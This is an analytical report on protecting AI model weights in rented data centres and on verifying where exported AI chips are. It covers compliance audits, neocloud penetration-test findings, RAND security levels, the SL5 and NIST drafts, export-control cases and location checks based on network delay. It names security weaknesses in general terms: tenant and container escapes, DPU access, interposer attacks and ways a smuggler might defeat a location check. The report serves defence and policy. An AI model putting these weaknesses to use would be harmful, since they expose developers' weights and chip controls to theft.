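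Cloud computing mostly falls outside the Act because it is a service. A chip that Amazon or Google designs, keeps in its own data centres and only rents out is probably outside too, since the company never places it on the market. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, instead requires cloud providers to report significant incidents to the authorities and, where appropriate, to tell customers about those likely to disrupt their service. Copying a model's weights might not disrupt the service, so providers might not have to tell customers about such a theft under this rule.

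Manufacturers must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw and what those users can do about it. For an accelerator, the obvious user is the cloud provider that bought it. A developer renting the machine might also count, but the chip designer often cannot know who that is.

### Who warns a developer that rents

Any developer can subscribe to the public bulletins, but it lacks a way to know whether a bulletin applies to its machines. A developer that runs its own attestation checks on the GPUs could automatically compare the attestation reports with NVIDIA's machine-readable bulletins and stop sending keys to vulnerable machines. The same check may not cover the BMC or the network cards, so the developer has to ask the provider about those.

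AWS's Firecracker bulletin is a good model for telling tenants whether a flaw affects them. AWS told every tenant in one sentence that the flaw did not affect its services, though tenants have to trust AWS on this. If a flaw does affect a service, a developer would need to know which of its machines had the vulnerable version, between which dates, and whether the provider had looked for signs of an attack. The contract should require the provider to give this information within a fixed number of hours.

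The developer is hardest to protect before the bulletin is published, when the chip designer and perhaps the largest cloud providers know about the flaw and the developer doesn't. A confidentiality agreement may forbid a cloud provider from warning the developer, but the provider could still move the developer's work to machines it has already updated, without explaining why.

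## Giving customers evidence that the infrastructure is secure

A developer's contract can require fast patches and prompt warnings, but the developer can't check that the infrastructure vendor complies by watching it install updates or wipe servers between customers. Vendors therefore employ compliance staff, who collect records, answer customers' questions and deal with auditors. Most of the evidence they provide comes from the vendor itself or an assessor the vendor pays.

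### What a developer can ask for

| Evidence | What it shows | Period it covers | Who usually pays the assessor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, such as ISO 27001 | The company has a system for managing security risks | Three years, with yearly check-ups | The vendor | Whether a particular machine is secure |
| Questionnaire | The vendor's own account of its practices | The day someone filled it in | Nobody, since the vendor assesses itself | Wrong or outdated answers |
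| Audit report, such as SOC 2 | Controls exist and, in a Type 2 report, worked | One date for Type 1; usually 3 to 12 months for Type 2 | The vendor | Anything outside the scope that the vendor chose |
| Design review | Flaws in an architecture or its code | The version under review | The vendor | Mistakes in building or configuring the product |
| Penetration test | Ways in that skilled testers found | A few days or weeks | The vendor, or the developer if the contract allows it | Ways in that the testers overlooked or that appeared later |
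| Live attestation | The firmware that a machine is running | The moment of the check | The developer, if it runs its own verifier | Some physical attacks, and flaws in genuine firmware |
| Inspection right | Conditions at the site | The day of the visit | The developer | Whatever happens between visits |

Cloud customers commonly start by asking for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls. Suppose a neocloud's policy is to cancel a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the policy and the system behind it are well designed. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks some employees who left during the period the report covers, checks when they lost access, and reports any cases where this took more than a day.

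The vendor decides which services the auditor examines and may leave out its own suppliers. A neocloud that rents space in someone else's data centre can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover the building's locks and guards. A developer should read the report's scope before the auditor's opinion.

NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* lists 16 compliance offerings besides a privacy policy. Seven concern information security or privacy:

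- a SOC 2 audit, which an outside firm carries out every year
- four ISO standards, covering security management, cloud security, personal data in clouds and privacy management
- two questionnaires, the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ and SIG Lite, which has about 150 questions

The other nine are for customs, car safety and security, quality, environmental management, energy use and a software edition for government systems. NVIDIA doesn't give the dates of its audits or list the products each one covers, and none of the descriptions mentions accelerator firmware. These are mostly standards for how a company runs itself, and a well-run company can still ship a chip with a serious flaw. A developer worried about firmware would do better to ask for a review under OCP's S.A.F.E. programme.

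NVIDIA asks for more specific evidence when it is the customer. In *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds*, NVIDIA (2026) requires the neoclouds that rent it GPU capacity to return all firmware to a known good state between tenants. Their machines must also check firmware signatures and attest to the firmware as they start. NVIDIA allows only one virtual machine on each GPU server, so tenants can't share a server. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* also requires neoclouds to wipe drives and GPU memory between tenants, keep BMCs on a restricted network and retain audit logs for at least 30 days.

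NVIDIA is more lenient about SOC 2 and accepts a Type 1 report, but it also publishes a test suite that checks most of its requirements. A small developer could copy the relevant requirements into its own contract and run the same tests. It would learn more from them than from another questionnaire.

Inspection rights are harder to get. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for critical computing services. But a model developer usually has to negotiate for these rights, and a provider with a waiting list for its chips can refuse.

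### What testers found at neoclouds

The research firm SemiAnalysis rates neoclouds and larger clouds in a series called ClusterMAX. It scores providers on ten criteria, including security, using hands-on tests, documents and customers' opinions, according to its *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. Version 2.0 of SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* covers 85 providers and rates one Platinum, five Gold, 12 Silver and 19 Bronze. CoreWeave announced in November 2025 that it was the one rated Platinum.

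These ratings compare providers with each other, and they combine security with price, storage and availability. A Gold provider is better overall than most of its competitors, but the rating doesn't mean that it could stop any particular kind of attacker.

The security findings are more useful than the ratings. Between April and July 2026, the firm's researchers tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for version 3.0. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, reported failures of isolation in several parts of the system:

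- **Running code as another customer.** One provider shared the software that managed its cluster among tenants, and much of it was at least two years out of date. The testers showed that one tenant could run code in another's environment, using two accounts of their own. A company that sells access to AI models was a tenant on the same infrastructure.
- **Reading everyone's logs.** The key behind one provider's monitoring dashboard opened the records of every customer, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.
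- **Seeing the neighbours.** A wrongly configured internal network at one provider revealed 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers.
- **Escaping containers.** At several providers, the testers could still exploit the Container Toolkit flaw that NVIDIA fixed in July 2025. A virtual machine around the container limited the damage.
- **Reaching the network card.** On at least one server, the tenant's side had a path to the processors of the DPU, the card that is supposed to enforce rules on the tenant.

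The last failure can persist after the customer who exploits it has left. The DPU stores its own operating system, so reinstalling the server's software between customers may leave an altered DPU in place. By default, the DPU trusts the server's administrator, and a customer who rents a whole machine is that administrator.

The testers looked for publicly known flaws and bad settings, and didn't need to discover any new flaws. Better routine maintenance would have prevented most of the problems. Only a handful of the neoclouds tracked security bulletins automatically, and most patched monthly or less often. Every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it within 90 days.

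The tested clusters may not match what ordinary customers get. The providers supplied them knowing who would examine them, so customers may get worse ones. But one provider blamed a missing network key on its rush to prepare the test machines, so customers' clusters may sometimes be better. Results also varied within a company. Azure passed all four version checks in one comparison but had an outdated NVIDIA driver in another environment. A developer therefore needs a test of the cluster it will use.

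A neocloud can also have impressive certificates that outsiders can't check against a test. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Corvex* that the company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, three ISO security certifications, the payment-card industry's certification and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. They couldn't rate Corvex because it had sold out of capacity. Corvex may well be as good as its certificates suggest, but a prospective customer would have to rely on the auditors' judgment.

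At GMO, a Silver provider with strict rules for its users, the reviewers found versions of the Container Toolkit with critical flaws that GMO's own scanners had already flagged. SemiAnalysis called the company's approach "security theater". An auditor who checked only whether GMO scanned for vulnerable software would have missed the problem.

### The attacker at each Security Level

A certificate rarely specifies which attackers the company can stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and defines five Security Levels according to which attackers each is likely to stop.

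| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, or insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
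| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels give buyers and vendors a shared way to describe how well model weights are protected. A neocloud that claims SL3 is saying that ten professionals with a million dollars would probably fail to steal the weights, whereas a promise of "state-of-the-art security" commits it to nothing specific. RAND has since defined five parallel levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that go into building a model.

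An auditor can't check a claim to SL3 from this table, however. The 2024 report includes preliminary benchmarks that roughly achieve each level, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND has been working on the more exact requirements an auditor needs for SL3, and the agenda for a workshop on 22 July listed a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on the "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). RAND doesn't appear to have published the standard yet. That is a pity, because organised crime threatens every company with valuable weights, and many developers could try to meet SL3 now.

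### The SL5 standard

SL5, the most demanding security level, already has a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project whose participants include AI developers, data-centre operators, chip providers and government specialists. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force aims for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

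The draft contains 43 controls in ten families. All but one come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The exception, an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chains. The task force added instructions for AI and chose controls that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It expects companies to also apply most controls from existing high-security standards.

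Under the draft, the most sensitive weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines in one building that run only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no outside connection. This setup suits a developer that uses its best model for its own research, but it rules out serving the same model to the public. No developer could therefore meet the draft with a model it sells through Bedrock.

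Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to require six security features in their accelerator contracts. Only the chip's designer and manufacturer can provide them, and they account for nine of the 43 controls.

| Feature | What it must do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust with a built-in identity | Keep keys where the server can't read them | SC-28(3) |
| Memory isolation | Let the accelerator itself refuse the server access | SC-49 |
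| Encrypted links | Protect data moving between accelerators | SC-8(1) |
| Code checks | Run only signed firmware and programs | SI-7(9), SI-7(10), SI-7(15) |
| Attestation | Prove the chip's identity and state to a distant party | IA-3 |
| Tamper protection | Resist and detect physical attack from manufacture onwards | SR-9, SR-9(1) |

Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design for manufacture. A developer that asks for memory isolation after seeing the finished chip will have to wait for a later generation. The draft therefore recommends that developers approach vendors while the architecture is still under discussion. For accelerators due in 2028, developers need to do this about now.

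Current chips don't meet the SL5 standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected area for memory isolation and code checks, while SL5 requires the accelerator to control these itself. This reliance is a weakness because the interposer attacks of 2025 broke the main processor's protection. Commercial chips also lack the defence SL5 calls for against composition attacks, in which an intruder combines several permitted operations to leak data. Firmware might address this by enforcing an approved order of operations. Developers could instead run only larger blocks of code that they have verified as a whole, which wouldn't need the vendor's help but would make their software more complicated.

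It is less clear whether the vendors will cooperate. The draft's acknowledgements name security chiefs from OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but nobody from NVIDIA, AMD or Intel. The list was unfinished and chip providers did take part, so their absence from it is only weak evidence of reluctance. The commercial problem is more serious. Adding tamper protection to every accelerator would raise costs for thousands of customers who don't expect an attack by a foreign state. The few developers who want it have to persuade a supplier that can already sell everything it makes.

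At least five other controls depend mainly on whoever owns the data centre. They cover unescorted access, double-door entrances, shielding against stray radio signals, armoured and alarmed cable routes, and a ban on wireless devices and cameras. A developer that rents the building can pay for these, but it can't carry them out itself.

Under the access rule, only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected area unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a chip vendor's engineer, needs a continuous escort. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so an SL5 site would need many cleared technicians or would leave broken machines idle for longer.

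The draft also has buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that memory isolation blocks the server's access to the accelerator's memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a sample is a good way to find a feature that doesn't work, but it would probably miss a few sabotaged chips. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 had a back door, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Even then, a chip with a well-hidden back door might pass every test.

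Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help, and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes a different approach, setting out a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models, with strict partitions and one-way data links.

### NIST's draft, and what is binding

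NIST took comments on its draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, from 27 July to 25 September 2026. The draft covers only an AI data centre's computing environment, meaning its access, management, computing and storage zones. Guo and Tomlinson compare this environment with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identify the differences.

They leave out the site's perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. A related NIST project will cover these, and Tomlinson presented a framework for a wider AI data-centre standard at the July workshop. The division makes sense for a government agency with several specialist offices, but the omitted subjects include most of what a developer renting machines has to take on trust.

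SP 800-239 is also a threat analysis with recommendations, not a list of requirements, so a vendor can't be certified against it. Its most useful advice for compliance teams is Guo and Tomlinson's argument that audits based on snapshots don't suit systems that change so often, and that operators need automatic, continuous records of who accessed data and models. A provider that kept such records could show a developer recent activity as well as past audit results.

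None of these AI-specific documents is binding, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains how that could change. US federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP already require contractors to follow SP 800-53, and some purchases also require SP 800-161. The final version of SP 800-239 could enter contracts the same way. The law firm adds that the draft describes security as a responsibility that operators share with tenants and model owners, but emphasizes the operator's duties more.

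SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are also voluntary unless a customer requires them. For a neocloud that wants NVIDIA as a customer, NVIDIA's requirements probably matter more now than anything NIST publishes.

### A claim about organised criminals

Suppose a developer rents a cluster from a neocloud, uses confidential computing and runs its own key server. It tells its customers that organised criminals couldn't steal its weights. That is true only if all of the following smaller claims are true.

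| Smaller claim | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The servers run approved firmware | Attestation for processors and accelerators; an inventory for BMCs and network cards | The developer for the first; the neocloud for the second |
| A stolen password isn't enough to get the decryption key | The key server's settings and logs | The developer |
| Another tenant can't reach the developer's machines | A penetration test of this cluster from a second account | The neocloud, unless the developer runs the test |
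| An intruder can't reach the management network | Its settings, and an attempt to reach it from a rented machine | The neocloud |
| The neocloud fixes known flaws before criminals use them | The dates of security bulletins and of updates to these machines | The neocloud |
| The weights can't leave unnoticed | A trial transfer that should trigger the gateway's limit | The neocloud and the developer |
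| A bribed technician can't open a server and take its secrets | None | Nobody |

If the seven claims are independent, a developer that is 95% sure of each should be only about 70% sure that all of them hold (0.95^7).

A criminal syndicate could easily afford to bribe a technician. RAND's SL3 attacker can spend about a thousand times the cost of an interposer attack, and such an attack can also defeat attestation. A SOC 2 auditor may confirm that every technician signed in, but the sign-in sheet doesn't record what they did to the servers. Camera footage would be better evidence if the developer had a right to see it and someone had time to review it.

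The developer could honestly make the narrower claim that its weights are well protected against criminals who attack over the network without help from the neocloud's staff. Customers might value that assurance after the ClusterMAX tests, but it falls short of SL3, which also requires protection against insiders.

### A new standard or an extension

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, argues for a dedicated standard. It gives three main reasons:

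- AI data centres face threats that other standards neglect, such as secrets leaking through a chip's power use or radio emissions, tampering before delivery, and the theft of very large files.
- Responsibility for stopping these attacks is spread over several companies, so each can leave the work to the others.
- A company bears only part of the cost when a foreign state steals its model, so it will tend to spend too little on security. With a standard, governments could make security a condition of purchases and exports, and careful companies could prove themselves to insurers and customers.

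IAPS wants the standard to arrive in phases, beginning with current good practice and rising towards protection against states.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues for extending existing standards. It surveyed the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The foundation agrees that they were not designed for AI training. For example, firewalls and inspection tools monitor traffic entering and leaving a building, but most of a training cluster's traffic moves between its own chips, too fast for the usual tools. The standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints. Developers save these copies of a partly trained model so they can restart after a fault, but anyone who steals one has stolen the model. Still, the foundation found that many existing controls apply, and it recommends adding an AI-specific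 layer to SP 800-53 instead of starting again.

The two proposals overlap, since the SL5 draft is both a dedicated AI standard and an extension of SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose that form because high-security organisations already use the SP 800-53 catalogue and can see exactly what is new. Extending the catalogue seems right for most requirements. Auditors already know how to check a visitor log or an access rule, and rewriting those requirements would waste years, but accelerators need new ones whichever document they go into.

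Neither approach fully covers developers who rent infrastructure. The foundation analysed training centres with a single owner and a single tenant, which leaves out developers who keep their weights in a neocloud shared with other customers. Those developers would gain most from IAPS's first phase. The failures in the ClusterMAX tests were in basic practices, so a modest standard that somebody enforced would help more neocloud customers than an excellent one for 2029.

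### Rewarding the paperwork

Any standard can end up measuring how well a company produces documents. In March 2026 an anonymous critic, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, had on a large scale produced fake evidence and drafted conclusions that auditors simply approved. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations include SOC 2 conclusions written before the audit period ended, and controls marked as effective without evidence of access reviews or logging. Delve denies the claims, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

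The allegations remain unproven, and they concern one supplier, not the auditors of NVIDIA or any large cloud provider. But the incentive behind them is real because, as Compliance Hub points out, the company that buys a compliance report isn't always the one that suffers if the report is wrong. A neocloud wants a clean SOC 2 report quickly and cheaply, and its auditor wants to be hired again next year.

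The SL5 draft has a similar weakness. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a building meets the rules, whereas a government would send an outside official. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. Self-certification seems unlikely to be enough at a level meant to stop the best-resourced spies in the world, particularly if the company has just spent heavily on the building.

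Independent testers have their own incentives, but they can at least publish unfavorable findings. After SemiAnalysis reported in April 2026 that it had seen other customers' endpoints on one provider's network, the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften the statement. The team said that engineers had since fixed the problem and that the wording could hurt the brand. SemiAnalysis corrected a date but kept the finding. An auditor hired by the provider would have been in a weaker position to refuse.

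Certificates are still worth asking for, mainly because a missing one is informative. A neocloud that can't produce a SOC 2 report probably hasn't written down who may enter its buildings or who removes old accounts. Having the report reveals much less about a neocloud's security than lacking one does. A developer with a limited budget should get the report, read its scope and exceptions, and spend the rest of the money on testing its own cluster from a second account, repeating the test after every major change.

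## Checking where chips are and who is using them

A developer can rent a second account from a neocloud to test whether it isolates its customers from one another, but this doesn't show who those customers are or whether the neocloud still has all the chips it bought. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China and several other countries, so it wants to know both, and it expects the companies that sell the chips to find out. At a chip designer, the trade compliance team does this job, working largely from documents that the buyer supplies.

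### From an order to an inspection

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia orders 4,000 GPUs. A compliance team would handle the order roughly as follows:

1. **Screening.** The team compares the buyer, its directors and its addresses with government lists. The main one is the Entity List, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules.
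2. **Ownership.** It traces the buyer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent company.
3. **End use.** It asks where the machines will stand, who will rent them and what for.
4. **Shipping.** The exporter gets any licence it needs and sends the machines to the declared address.
5. **Inspection.** After delivery, someone visits the site and checks that the chips are there.
6. **Warning signs.** If an answer doesn't add up at any stage, the team pauses the sale, asks more questions, and refuses or reports the buyer if the answers are bad.

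Screening by name is the weakest step, because a smuggler can register a new company faster than BIS can list it. In September 2025 BIS therefore extended the restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). BIS adds the stakes together, so the restrictions would cover a neocloud owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. A single listed owner with 30% wouldn't be enough, but BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag that calls for more checks. BIS then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It should apply again now unless BIS has extended the suspension.

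A simple power calculation can expose a buyer's false account of the end use. An eight-GPU server of the H100 generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 4,000 GPUs need about 5 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's building has only a 1-megawatt connection, most of the chips are going somewhere else.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they submit monthly reports. An American cloud company building in Malaysia therefore faces less delay than a Malaysian one.

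The chip designer often isn't the exporter, since server makers buy many of its chips and sell complete machines. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the allegation is true, NVIDIA could have screened its own customer thoroughly and still missed the diversion, because that customer was a well-known California company.

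Inspectors can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a tenth of the 4,000 chips were missing and an inspector asked to see 50 chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding all 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be about 60%, so small thefts are much harder to catch. The inspector should choose the serial numbers on arrival, because a buyer with a week's notice might borrow the missing machines back. The inspector should also check each chip's cryptographic identity, because anyone can print a label.

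A compliance officer who wants to stop a profitable sale can point to the penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through its Korean subsidiary to a restricted company in China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Bosch reported its own illegal shipments to Huawei and cooperated with the investigation. Its penalty, in June, was half the value of the goods. The cases differ in other ways, but a company that suspects it has sold to a smuggler has a good financial reason to tell BIS early.

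### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed International has raised more doubts about NVIDIA's checks than any other customer. The Singapore company supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). US officials suspect that it also passed some of its NVIDIA chips to China.

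Moving restricted chips into China without a licence was illegal, but renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company generally wasn't, since BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power through a cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, sets out this history. Evidence that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's machines therefore doesn't show that anyone smuggled chips.

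According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, BIS's latest rule includes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA sold chips to Megaspeed | Established |
| Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies | The Associated Press reports it as fact |
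| The deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed came to $12 billion | Press reports give this figure |
| Megaspeed passed chips to China | US officials suspect it, but it remains unproven |
| NVIDIA believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips | Huang denies having believed it, and investigations continue |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) repeats the $12 billion figure from other reports.

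Jensen Huang answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, cited reports that American chips had reached Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using other American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said he would demand that NVIDIA preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records both opening statements, which are accusations and not findings.

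Huang testified that he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them to China. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Both statements are about what people believed, so they could be true even if thousands of chips went to China.

The legal test under US export rules is whether a company had "knowledge" of a fact, meaning it was aware of a high probability that the fact was true. Officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Investigators will therefore want to know what the compliance team asked about Megaspeed, what answers it got, and whether anyone overruled a concern. Huang's written statement describes the team's general duties but none of its checks on Megaspeed.

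If chips did go to China, more than one check could have missed them. A young company in Singapore may not be on any list. Megaspeed's Chinese customers were a weak warning sign while it was lawful to serve them, and they gave the company an ordinary reason to buy a lot of chips. Inspection was therefore the check most likely to have exposed a diversion, but an inspection only shows where chips are on the day it takes place.

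### Measuring distance by delay

A chip that answers messages over a network can show roughly where it is every day, because no signal can travel faster than light.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later. The signals can have travelled at most about 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The greatest possible distance in kilometres is about 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

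The chip is usually closer than this limit, since cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can't make it look nearer. The southern coast of China's Hainan island is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, whatever the smuggler did to the equipment. A data centre on a slow connection might fail the test even if the chip is where the owner says it is, and the owner would then need another way to prove its location.

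The designer of such a check has to allow for a few complications:

- Radio and satellite laser links carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, half as fast again as fibre. A cautious verifier would treat a 2-millisecond reply as proof of 300 kilometres.
- The chip takes time to prepare its answer. If that takes 10 milliseconds, the limit grows by 1,000 kilometres unless the verifier knows the exact time and can subtract it.
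- Part of northern Thailand is less than 200 kilometres from China, so one server there couldn't tell which country a chip was in. Timings from several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

The server must also verify which chip replied. As in attestation, the chip uses its private key to sign a fresh random number from the server.

The key must be impossible to extract from the chip. Otherwise a smuggler could copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore, send the GPU to China, and use the computer to answer every question on time. If the smuggler instead left the key in the GPU and had the computer forward the questions to China, the signed replies would come back too late.

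A disconnected chip can't respond to a location check. A missing response is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chip is, and honest operators also switch machines off for repairs. Under the draft SL5 standard, the most secure sites would keep their most sensitive weights on a network with no outside connection, so chips there couldn't respond to a distant server. These sites would need a trusted server inside the building, or inspectors.

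### What Fleet Intelligence measures

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data-centre operators monitor their own GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, writes that it displays a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. The tool is free and open source.

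On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, which it now describes as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA didn't explain in the announcement how the tool establishes location. This matters because a signed reply timed by an outside server is much stronger evidence than an address the customer typed in. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, NVIDIA had earlier confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

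Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. xAI installed about that many in a single data centre in 2024, so the tool covers only a small part of what NVIDIA has sold. The new requirement should raise the number, but it leaves out American neoclouds, foreign companies that run GPUs for their own use, and machines that a middleman diverts before any neocloud installs them.

A dishonest neocloud could also install the tool and later disconnect some of its machines. NVIDIA could then use the list of GPUs that had stopped reporting to choose sites for its inspections. The list would be of little use unless somebody at NVIDIA could stop further sales to that customer.

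Honest companies have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved. He supported additional safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced more checks. Faster approval for operators whose chips report reliably would address part of his complaint.

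A model developer that rents from one of these neoclouds should ask what data the tool sends to NVIDIA. Chip health data could reveal when a training run began and how many GPUs it used, which matters because NVIDIA also trains its own models. The neocloud is NVIDIA's customer, so the developer may have no say in the tool's settings unless its contract gives it one.

### Compulsory tracking and kill switches

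Requiring a chip to report its location is a much smaller step than requiring a kill switch, which would let someone disable the chip remotely. An attacker who stole the keys behind a location check could hide a smuggled chip, but one who stole the keys to a kill switch could shut down a developer's or hospital's whole cluster.

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find and use them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it sold. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to decrypt calls, which NVIDIA said let malicious parties tamper with the software. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had announced that it was investigating whether NVIDIA's H20 chips contained such features,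 according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. NVIDIA therefore had a commercial reason to be emphatic, but its security argument is sound.

The argument against hardware backdoors is much less persuasive against location checks. NVIDIA itself distinguished a hardware backdoor from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder. Fleet Intelligence seems acceptable under that distinction, although NVIDIA has now made it compulsory for many customers.

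The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification but no kill switch. Some policy experts told Export Compliance Daily that even location verification would raise privacy concerns and could lead to more intrusive controls. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, already plans to introduce a stricter one in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. If chips had to check for a valid licence before running, refusing to renew the licence would act as a kill switch.

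Opponents also doubt that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had been far more confident in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so the claim rests on his recollection.

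The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the bill allows several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and, as the toughest option, location signals from the chip. NVIDIA already inspects customers' sites, so it could comply with the mildest version. The association's doubts make most sense for location signals, which would require its members to adapt many different chips.

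Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. That wording largely answers the association's objection, since the department couldn't demand something infeasible, but it also allows a weak rule. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections would count and that nothing requires them to be unannounced. This is a serious weakness, because a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

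The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. A sum this small suggests that companies would do nearly all the checking themselves.

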